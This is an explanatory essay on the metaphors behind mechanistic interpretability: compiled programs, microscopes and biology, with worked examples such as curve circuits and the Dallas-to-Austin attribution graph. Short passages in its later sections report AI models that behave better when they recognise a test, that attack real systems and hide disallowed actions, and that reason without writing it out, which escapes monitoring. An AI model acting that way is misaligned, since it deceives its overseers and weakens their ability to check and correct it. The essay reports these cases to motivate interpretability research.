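# Reverse engineering, microscopes and biology: the guiding metaphors of mechanistic interpretability

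## What the field studies and why it explains itself by analogy

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the internal parts and steps that produce it. Neural networks underlie current chatbots, image classifiers and most other AI products. Their makers can read every number inside them but usually cannot explain why a given input leads to a given output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to how people build networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

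Neural networks are unfamiliar objects, so researchers compare them to better-known ones. They liken a network to a compiled computer program, to an organism under a microscope, and to a brain in which an experimenter can record every cell. These comparisons affect what researchers look for inside networks and how they interpret what they find, so it matters how well the comparisons fit.

### How a network computes

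A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image classifier, the input is the colour values of the pixels and the output is a score for each category, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". The network computes the output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed rule to the total. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues examined in *Zoom In* (2020), the neuron passes on the total if it is above zero and passes on zero otherwise.

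Suppose a neuron receives input from two earlier neurons, one that responds to wheels and one that responds to fur. The wheel input has a weight of 2 and the fur input a weight of −3, so the neuron computes

output = max(0, 2 × wheel − 3 × fur).

On a photograph of a car, the wheel neuron might give 0.9 and the fur neuron 0.1. The total is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5, so the neuron fires at that value. On a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the inputs might be 0.6 and 0.8. The total is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, which is below zero, so the neuron does not fire. The positive weight excites the neuron and the negative weight inhibits it, so it works as a crude car detector. The neurons' outputs, called activations, change with every input, while the weights, also called parameters, stay the same.

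Language models follow the same scheme. Their input is text cut into word-like pieces, and they also have components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier pieces to later ones.

Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's output on an example with the output people want, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose the car neuron gave 1.5 when 2.0 would have led to a better final answer. Raising the wheel weight by 0.1 would raise the neuron's output by 0.09, while raising the fur weight by 0.1 would raise it by only 0.01. The usual procedure moves each weight in proportion to its effect, so the wheel weight moves nine times as far. Training repeats these corrections for all the weights at once, over an enormous number of examples. By 2022, the largest language models already had hundreds of billions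 of weights (Olah, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, 2022).

People choose the training examples, the measure of error and the arrangement of the layers, but they don't choose the weights of 2 and −3 or decide that there should be a neuron for wheels. The labels "wheel" and "fur" in the example are not part of the network's arithmetic, and a real network has no such labels. A researcher can read the two weights but has to work out what the neurons they connect respond to. Until then, the researcher can't interpret the weights, which is why Olah treats interpreting activations as arguably the field's central task.

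### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. InceptionV1, for example, has features for dogs' heads and for curves at a certain angle. A direction is a weighted mixture of the neurons in one layer or, in the simplest case, a single neuron.

Researchers dispute the definition. Olah finds it too human-centred because it leaves out any feature for which people have no concept. He prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature, but Olah objects that an arbitrary mixture such as "car and cat" would then be as much a feature as "car". In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers also confusingly use "feature"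 both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and for the thing in the world that it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Learning what a network represents may leave open how it represents it, and vice versa.

A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them, which together carry out a computation. The wheel neuron, the fur neuron, the car neuron and their two weights would form a very small circuit. The circuits Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features. One of them, in InceptionV1, combines wheel and window detectors into a car detector.

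Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the three share some subtle visual quality, Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared quality. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read because, if two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features.

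The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A layer of two neurons, whose activations may be negative as well as positive, is enough to show how this can work. Let the layer represent three features by three pairs of activations:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

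A later neuron measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each of the layer's two activations by the matching number in that feature's pair and adding the products. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and for C. The rule that turns negative totals into zero removes the two false readings. Three features therefore fit into two neurons if they appear one at a time. When A and B appear together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are each only about 0.5. Superposition therefore causes few errors if the features seldom occur together. It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret, since the first neuron's activation changes for all three features.

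### The word "mechanistic"

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in public in the Circuits thread, a series of articles by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), machine learning at the time mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's answer on one image. Doubts about these maps were growing, and Olah wanted a name that would set the study of circuits apart from them. A saliency map of a car photograph might highlight the wheels, but it would not show which weights and intermediate steps led from the wheels to the answer "car".

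The word has since acquired four meanings, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it turns input into output. This requires causal methods such as intervention, which means changing an internal part of the network and measuring the effect on its behaviour. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". It locates an earlier "A" and, together with other heads, retrieves what came next. In the broad technical sense, any study of a network's weights or activations counts as mechanistic, causal or not.

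The other two meanings are about people. "Mechanistic" can refer to work by one community, which grew up largely on blogs and forums and attracted many people who worried that AI might threaten human survival. The word can also cover all interpretability research. Specialists in language processing had been analysing the internals of neural networks since about 2016, often with similar methods, and many adopted the label as the newer community gained money and attention.

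This history has produced some odd classifications. A popular 2022 guide by the researcher Neel Nanda counted activation patching, a form of intervention, as mechanistic, but excluded the paper Nanda credited with the technique. Mechanistic researchers are also using gradient-based attribution again, although this family of methods includes the saliency maps that Olah wanted to leave behind.

Researchers are still trying to settle the definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires, among other things, that an explanation be falsifiable and cover the causal process from end to end. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the induction head, one of the field's best-known findings, would fail an end-to-end test because it is only one component of the path from input to output. Barez and colleagues define the field more broadly, as the study of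 a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour, and trace its history back to work from the 1980s, long before the name existed.

Researchers disagree about the field's name and, more seriously, about evidence. They can now observe a great deal inside a network, but according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), the field still lacks a general logic for inferring mechanisms from those observations. Comparisons with older fields fill part of that gap. Engineers, biologists and neuroscientists each have some idea of what parts make up the things they study and what it would take to explain them, and a good comparison lets a newcomer borrow that idea.

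### What an analogy can and cannot do

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a classic account of such borrowing in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). She sorted the properties of two compared things into three groups. The positive analogy contains the properties they are known to share, the negative analogy contains those on which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy contains those not yet known to belong to either group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with the old comparison between gas molecules and billiard balls. Mass belongs to the positive analogy because both have it, and colour belongs to the negative analogy because only billiard balls have it. Whether the two behave alike in a certain kind of collision experiment is a question for research, so it belongs to the neutral analogy.

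The three groups reflect what people know at a particular time, so their contents change. Frigg, in *Models and Theories* (2023), uses the example of the earth and the moon. Whether the moon has a core like the earth's was long an open question. Researchers recently found that it does, so the core moved from the neutral to the positive analogy.

An analogy is useful in research because its neutral part suggests something to test. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and conduction by metals. He also knew that metal points attract the laboratory fluid, but nobody knew whether they attract lightning. Franklin thought it probable, given the other similarities, and added, "Let the experiment be made." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* uses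 the case to show that an analogy can make a hypothesis plausible even when nobody knows of a causal link between the known similarities and the proposed one.

The same step can go wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists compared the ether, the medium in which they supposed light to travel, with mechanical systems, and concluded that it had a material constitution. Frigg describes the material constitution as a neutral item that people wrongly moved to the positive side. Other physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating body, until quantum mechanics gave a different explanation. An analogy can also hold in simple cases and fail in harder ones. Bohr's model of the atom worked for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* recounts. Franklin's guess and the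 physicists' guess about the ether both rested on real similarities, but those similarities could not show, before a test, whether either guess was right.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers describe their goal as "carving neural networks at their joints", a phrase that goes back to Plato. Williams and colleagues object that the metaphor rests on the unexamined assumption that a network has one natural division into parts. Current methods extract more or fewer features, coarser or finer, depending on the experimenter's settings. Someone who believes in a single natural division will see this as a defect in the method. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells or molecules depending on the question, and that no single level is correct. They grant that some interpretability researchers already think this way. In Hesse's terms, the single correct division is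 a neutral item that the metaphor makes easy to mistake for a positive one.

Known differences need judgement too. Hesse held that an analogy becomes unacceptable once we learn that the less familiar thing lacks an essential property of the familiar one. In Hesse's view, the comparison of heat with a flowing fluid failed when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters that which properties are essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. The colour of billiard balls, for example, doesn't matter when they are used to explain the pressure of a gas.

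The comparisons with programs, organisms and brains need the same scrutiny. What in each corresponds to a weight, an activation or a feature? What does the comparison lead researchers to expect of networks without having checked? Which parts of a program, an organism or a brain have no counterpart in a network, and does anyone's conclusion depend on them?

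## Reverse engineering: the network as a compiled program

Programmers write source code, which is text with named variables and commands that people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of numbers that a processor can execute, and usually discards the names and comments. Someone who has only the binary, such as a security researcher looking for flaws in a product, must work out what the program does. This is called software reverse engineering, and turning a binary back into something like source code is called decompiling.

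In 2022 Olah compared mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, item by item. The last column of the table adds what each pair has in common.

| Ordinary software | Neural network | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Recovers a readable account from unreadable numbers |
| Program binary | Weights | Fixes what the system does on every input |
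| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture | Carries out the instructions |
| Memory (program state) | Activations of a layer | Holds intermediate results, which change from run to run |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | Stands for one thing within that memory |

In the car detector described earlier, the weights 2 and −3 are the instructions. The rule "multiply, add up, replace negatives with zero" belongs to the architecture. The activations 0.9 and 0.1 are the contents of memory, and "wheel" and "fur" are variable names that a researcher has to supply.

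### Why the comparison puts features first

Olah uses the comparison to argue for a research priority, starting from the number of possible inputs. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. Checking a billion of them every second would take some 40 trillion years, and each further pixel would double the time. Nobody can therefore understand an image classifier by checking its output for every possible input. Looking only at realistic images helps less than one might hope, because a new object could enter any photograph from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with very few inputs, or by studying only how a network behaves close to one particular input, which is roughly what saliency maps do.

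Programs also have too many possible inputs to check one by one, so programmers read the code instead. Olah's example is the line y = x + 5. If x is a 32-bit whole number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the line gives the result for all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input. That description is enormous, but compiled operating systems are very large too, and people have often eventually understood such programs.

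But a reader who doesn't know what x and y represent can't tell what the line is for. The binary might contain only an instruction to take the number at one memory address, add 5 and store the result at another. The instruction might compute a person's age in five years, or add a delivery charge to a price. The reverse engineer has to work out what the number represents from the rest of the program, perhaps by noticing that it prints a dollar sign in front of the result.

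Before that, the engineer must know where one variable ends and the next begins. Two neighbouring bytes holding 1 and 44 could be two small numbers or one larger number, 1 × 256 + 44 = 300. Activations pose the same problem. In the two-neuron layer described earlier, activations of 0.5 and 0.87 meant that features A and B were both present, and neither activation could be interpreted alone. Olah concludes that researchers must first divide activations into pieces they can understand independently. He thinks this matters more than whether a network has tidy modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to read, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

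Without that division, a weight between polysemantic neurons is hard to interpret. In the earlier example, two neurons have five meanings each, so the single weight connecting them stands for 25 possible relations. Suppose that weight is 2 and one of the first neuron's meanings is cat faces. The network multiplies the first neuron's activation by 2 whatever caused it. Training may have made the weight positive because cat faces are evidence for one of the second neuron's meanings, in which case the other 24 pairings are side effects that other neurons cancel out. Alternatively, several pairings may matter. The researcher can't tell which is true from the weight alone, and has to use other neurons to separate the meanings before interpreting it.

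It is usually easier to tell what each piece of memory holds in software than what each neuron represents in a network, because processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep one thing in each byte. Olah sees a similar pressure in networks. A rule such as replacing negatives with zero acts on each neuron separately, so it often favours features that line up with single neurons. Polysemantic neurons are the exceptions, since each one responds to several unrelated features.

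On this argument, reverse engineering a network would require it to have independent, interpretable features that correspond to a program's variables. Programs have variables because programmers think in variables, and Olah only assumes for the sake of argument that networks have such features. Whether they do is part of what Hesse calls the neutral analogy, and only research on networks can settle it.

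### The curve detectors

The strongest early evidence came from InceptionV1. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images, and *Curve Detectors* proposed neurons that respond to curves as a test case. These neurons were only a modest step beyond edge detectors, which most researchers already accepted, and artificial curves are easy to generate. The paper argued that complete reverse engineering would become possible if every neuron and circuit were meaningful, though its authors already knew that some neurons were not meaningful.

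In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues worked out the curve neurons' algorithm from the weights, then used its core ideas to build an artificial version from scratch. A curve is roughly a chain of short lines, each at a slightly different angle from the last, so a designer can make a curve detector by giving positive weights to line detectors that match the chain and negative weights to those that cut across it. When the researchers presented synthetic curves of many radii and orientations to both sets of neurons, the hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones.

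Rebuilding a circuit is a demanding test, because a builder cannot choose weights from a vague label such as "curve detector". This comparison, however, varied the curves in only a few respects, so the space of inputs was small enough to survey. Olah argues that researchers cannot count on this. Curves were also a favourable case. Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the same research effort found almost no easily interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer.

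### How reverse engineers work

The comparison also depends on what software reverse engineering is like in practice. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* records a conversation between Nanda and Itay Yona, an expert in software reverse engineering. Nanda had pictured reverse engineers turning whole binaries back into source code. Yona said they rarely try, and that doing so would waste an enormous amount of time. Program files can be hundreds of megabytes, and the engineer usually wants to understand one function or find one vulnerability.

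Yona's example was a copy of Photoshop that requires a serial number. The engineer knows that a wrong number brings up a warning box, so they set a breakpoint, an instruction to halt, at every place where the code opens such a box. When they type a wrong number, the program halts at the place that opens this warning, and they can trace the chain of running functions back to the code that checks the number. Interpretability researchers similarly run a network on a chosen input to find the parts involved in a behaviour.

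Reverse engineers also look for telltale patterns. Most code rarely multiplies fractional numbers, so a block of code that does so heavily and takes images as input is very likely decompressing them. By analogy, Nanda suggested training a toy network to show some behaviour, working out its circuit, and then scanning a large network for the same pattern. A match would be suggestive evidence but not proof.

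These shortcuts rely on knowledge that interpretability researchers mostly lack. Software represents images and other inputs in standard ways that an engineer can learn once. Finding out how a network represents its inputs is hard and takes much of the effort. Yona also tries to think like the programmer, asking which of several ways to write a function a person would have chosen. Researchers can't ask this about a network because nobody chose its weights.

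Reverse engineers also rely on software to read binaries. Tools such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja, which draw on decades of research and engineering, can run for hours on a large binary before a person starts work. They map the order in which instructions can run, trace how data moves and produce text that resembles source code. A recognised pattern can then replace many instructions, so a complicated-looking block becomes "copy this text to another place". The induction head may be an early example of such a pattern in networks. If the analogy holds, people will understand large networks only after they have automated much of the analysis.

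### No source code to check against

The absence of a programmer also means that a network has no original source code that could settle which interpretation of it is correct. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts generative AI with a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. If two engineers decompiled the app differently, they could in principle check their versions against the code its programmers wrote.

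The form a reverse-engineered description should take is also open. Barez and colleagues point out that in the 1990s, before anyone spoke of circuits in this sense, Giles and others used finite-state automata to describe networks that read a sentence piece by piece. A finite-state automaton is a machine that has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as each piece of input arrives.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the field's own standards. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1.

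More than one algorithm computes XOR. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. Both always give the right answer, but their intermediate steps differ, so one would expect inspecting the network to show which algorithm it uses.

A standard way to test whether a network implements an algorithm is to swap intermediate values in both. Suppose A and B are both 1. In the first algorithm, "A or B" and "A and B" are then both 1, so the output is 0. If we replace the value of "A and B" with the 0 it would have if B were 0, the output changes to 1. If certain neurons carry "A and B", then giving them the activations they have when A is 1 and B is 0 should also change the network's output to 1. The algorithm passes perfectly if every such swap has the same effect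 on the algorithm and on the network.

Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and each passed perfectly at several locations. They also worked in the opposite order, first finding circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without the rest of the network and then interpreting the neurons in them. Many circuits made no errors, and each had several valid interpretations. Two explanations can coexist harmlessly if they answer different questions or use different levels of detail, but the experiment kept the question and the level of detail the same.

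Networks this small cannot show how many rival explanations a large language model would have, and nobody can list them all for a model that large. A circuit is a selection of a network's connections, and even 100 connections allow 2¹⁰⁰ selections, as many as there are black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Adolfi and others for the conclusion that enumerating all the circuits of a complex model is computationally intractable. Practical methods instead assess components individually to decide which belong in the circuit. These methods may find a good circuit but cannot show that it is the only one. Reading the code was meant to spare researchers an impossible survey of inputs, but establishing which code is there requires a survey of the same size.

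Different source programs can compile to the same binary, so a decompiled program may differ from the original, but it is still useful if it predicts what the binary does and shows where to change it. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar standard for networks, under which an explanation only has to support prediction or control. That standard is reasonable for many uses but less reassuring for safety, because tests on a large network cover only a sample of inputs, and two explanations that pass every test may give different predictions for an untested input. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares how networks implement an interpretation, partly because distances between numerical computations are easier to define than distances between symbolic algorithms.

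### Whether there is a program to recover

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object to the field's underlying assumption that AI reasoning runs through specific processes humans can grasp. They regard large networks as complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists predict the weather without tracing molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise begin with patterns across many neurons.

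Their main argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation a person can grasp. The weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A shorter explanation also has to leave something out, likely the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

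Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. In one case, DeepMind researchers spent months studying a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, and the components they found performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. This is relevant evidence, but the list also includes saliency maps, a method that Olah wanted to distinguish from the study of circuits when he named the field.

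The best reply to the compression argument is that reverse engineering was never meant to produce a short explanation. Olah warned in 2022 that people wanted short explanations and should expect something at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. No one can hold the source code of an operating system in mind, but engineers can read it a piece at a time, provided the pieces make sense separately. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defends a hypothesis of this kind, that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract. The dispute is then about whether networks divide into pieces that make sense separately.

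Cammarata now thinks that most neurons do have one main job, and that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. He reports that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture make 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its loosest measure. He calls his essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

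Other researchers were more reserved, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. His percentage and Cammarata's measure different things. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* divided reverse engineering into understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. Cammarata's figures concern the first step, which is like naming a program's variables and leaves the rest of the program to be worked out.

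The argument about rare cases is harder to answer. A complete decompilation would include them, but nobody has one for a large model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, wrote that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should still help, provided other techniques fill the gaps. That is a good case for partial understanding, but partial understanding lacks the guarantee that made complete reverse engineering attractive for safety.

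### Two teams change their aims

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

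The team said it was disappointed with progress on the ambitious goal. Sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, still reproduced those activations with considerable error, and the error showed no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when an experimenter disables a part, which makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models had begun to write out long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so the computation researchers had to explain was far more complicated. These new abilities also gave researchers more interesting behaviour to study.

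One case showed the team that partial understanding of a model could be useful. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than the far more elaborate sparse autoencoders. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the case to argue for tying research to concrete safety goals.

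Google DeepMind kept ambitious reverse engineering as one of several bets and did not ask others to stop. It wants to judge such work by its success on practical tasks rather than by how closely a readable copy matches the original. The team also kept many of the older tools, including sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. In one respect, the new approach is closer to Yona's trade than the old one, because it starts with a particular question and studies only as much of the system as the answer requires.

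Some researchers think the change could keep the field from making its largest discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. The team does allow for work driven by curiosity, but recommends that researchers spend no more than about two weeks on it before looking for a task to validate their findings. Some researchers still pursue the older aim. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work in that area.

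Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) describes the team's historical focus as a long-term effort to fully understand how networks work by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey puts more weight on urgent demand than on disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know why. The team therefore prioritises monitoring activations for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into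 words, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on model cognition and generalisation, but now studies cognition at different levels of abstraction, which brings part of its work closer to the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended.

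## The microscope and biology: the network as an organism

Biologists study systems that nobody wrote, so they have no source code to check their explanations against, and they begin by observing. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed studying neural networks the same way, with the microscope as their precedent.

Microscopes contributed little to science at first. By the essay's account they languished for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* (1665), a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Cell biology then became more than a careful kind of zoology, because it had a new object of study. Olah and colleagues wondered whether interpretability was at a similar, if more modest, turning point. Most researchers were looking for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. The essay asked what they would find if they spent thousands of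 hours tracing individual neurons and the weights between them. ("Microscope AI" is a different idea, in which people train a model and learn about the world from its insides instead of deploying it.)

The essay modelled its main claims on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839.

| | Schwann on cells | *Zoom In* on neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organisation in living things | Features are the fundamental unit of networks and correspond to directions |
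| 2 | A cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms | Weights connect features to form circuits |
| 3 | Cells form freely, much as crystals do | Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks |

Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims. His third was badly wrong, since new cells come from the division of existing ones. Olah and colleagues chose him partly because of this error. They see value in stating a strong version of a belief even if it may prove false. A weak claim, such as "some neurons are sometimes interpretable", would be consistent with almost any result. But they also meant their claims as advice about how to study networks, which makes them harder to refute, because features could be useful units without being fundamental ones.

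The essay also used Hooke to defend qualitative research. Some interpretability researchers worried that others did not take their work seriously because it consisted of pictures and descriptions rather than benchmark scores. Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. They still wanted claims that could be proved wrong, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. The defence works against the complaint that descriptions are unscientific, but it is less help in deciding which descriptions will last, since Schwann also worked from observation and his theory came more than 170 years after Hooke's drawings.

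### Universality

How much a biology of networks could achieve depends on the third claim, universality. Olah and colleagues imagined a world in which every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists in that world might stop studying cells in general and study only a few important species. Similarly, if every network had its own kinds of features and circuits, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on each new model.

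The essay described its evidence as anecdotal. It reported curve detectors in four families of image classifier. It also reported high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, and help to locate the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. Both are simple features from early layers. The essay set a much higher standard for a proper test. Researchers would have to show that the same features form in many models, and not just correlated ones, such as a fur detector and a dog-body detector that respond to many of the same photographs. They would then have to show that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each model.

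Later evidence is broader but mostly falls short of that standard. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review studies in which networks with different starting weights, sizes and architectures learned similar representations. The similarity extends to representations in image models and text models, and it grows as models improve. They liken this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar solutions to similar problems, but caution that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Two networks could also represent the same things but compute with them differently, so the universality of circuits needs separate evidence.

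### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the biological approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They compare training with evolution because a simple training procedure produces complicated mechanisms, just as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms.

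Evolution and training differ in ways the comparison leaves out. Evolution selects among variants that arise without any calculation of which changes would help, whereas training calculates which way to move each weight to reduce an error measure that people choose. In Hesse's terms, these differences belong to the negative analogy. They barely weaken the paper's conclusion, which requires only that a simple process can have intricate results. But they would matter to anyone who inferred that a network must have drives or instincts because evolved animals do.

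Journalists have taken up the comparison. TechSpot, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, described researchers who study language models as biologists might study unfamiliar organisms. It also reported the view of Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Biology paper, that people grow models rather than build them. TechSpot contrasted the biological approach with treating models as mathematical objects, which is misleading because the researchers' tools are mathematical.

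The paper also compares features to cells, as the basic units of a larger system. It warns against taking this literally, because cells are well defined while the notion of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. A membrane marks where a cell ends, but nobody has found an equivalent boundary around a feature.

The introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that Austin is the capital of Texas. Haiku might do something similar, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

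To find out, the team used a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described in a companion paper. Haiku's neurons are mostly polysemantic, so the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate them with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They worked out what each feature represents from passages of text that activate it. The imitation is imperfect, so on each prompt they added "error nodes", which make up the difference between the two models but can't be interpreted. They kept Haiku's attention heads and fixed the heads' behaviour to what it was on that prompt.

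The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on this prompt. They removed features that contributed little and grouped related ones by hand. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming groups together promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the shortcut operates alongside the two-step route. Systems biologists call this arrangement a coherent feedforward loop and often find it in living things.

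All this describes the replacement model, so the team checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain that answer. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes worked too, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly.

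The same circuit may exist in other models. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling of features, reports that Arora and others found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model from Meta. This is closer to what *Zoom In* called for than a general similarity of representations, because it concerns the steps of a computation. But the comparison covers only one kind of question, and in both cases people interpreted the attribution graphs by hand.

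### How far the tool resembles a microscope

Lindsey and colleagues call their method a microscope. An optical microscope relies on laws of light that hold whatever is on the slide, but the replacement model used in their method is itself a neural network, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to inspect. They also design it to use few features at once, so finding that a few features explain an answer is partly a result of the design.

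Unlike a microscope, which forms an image of the specimen itself, an attribution graph shows a stand-in for the model. A chain of influence in the stand-in may not exist in the original, a problem Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Their interventions only partly guard against this, because the technique holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, which guarantees some of the effects the graph predicts. They acknowledge this limitation and give most weight to changes in the model's final output that the technique does not guarantee, such as the switch to Sacramento.

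The copied attention patterns leave another gap, because the graph can show that information about Dallas influenced the last word of the prompt but not why the attention heads fetched it. The error nodes at least indicate how much of the computation the features have missed.

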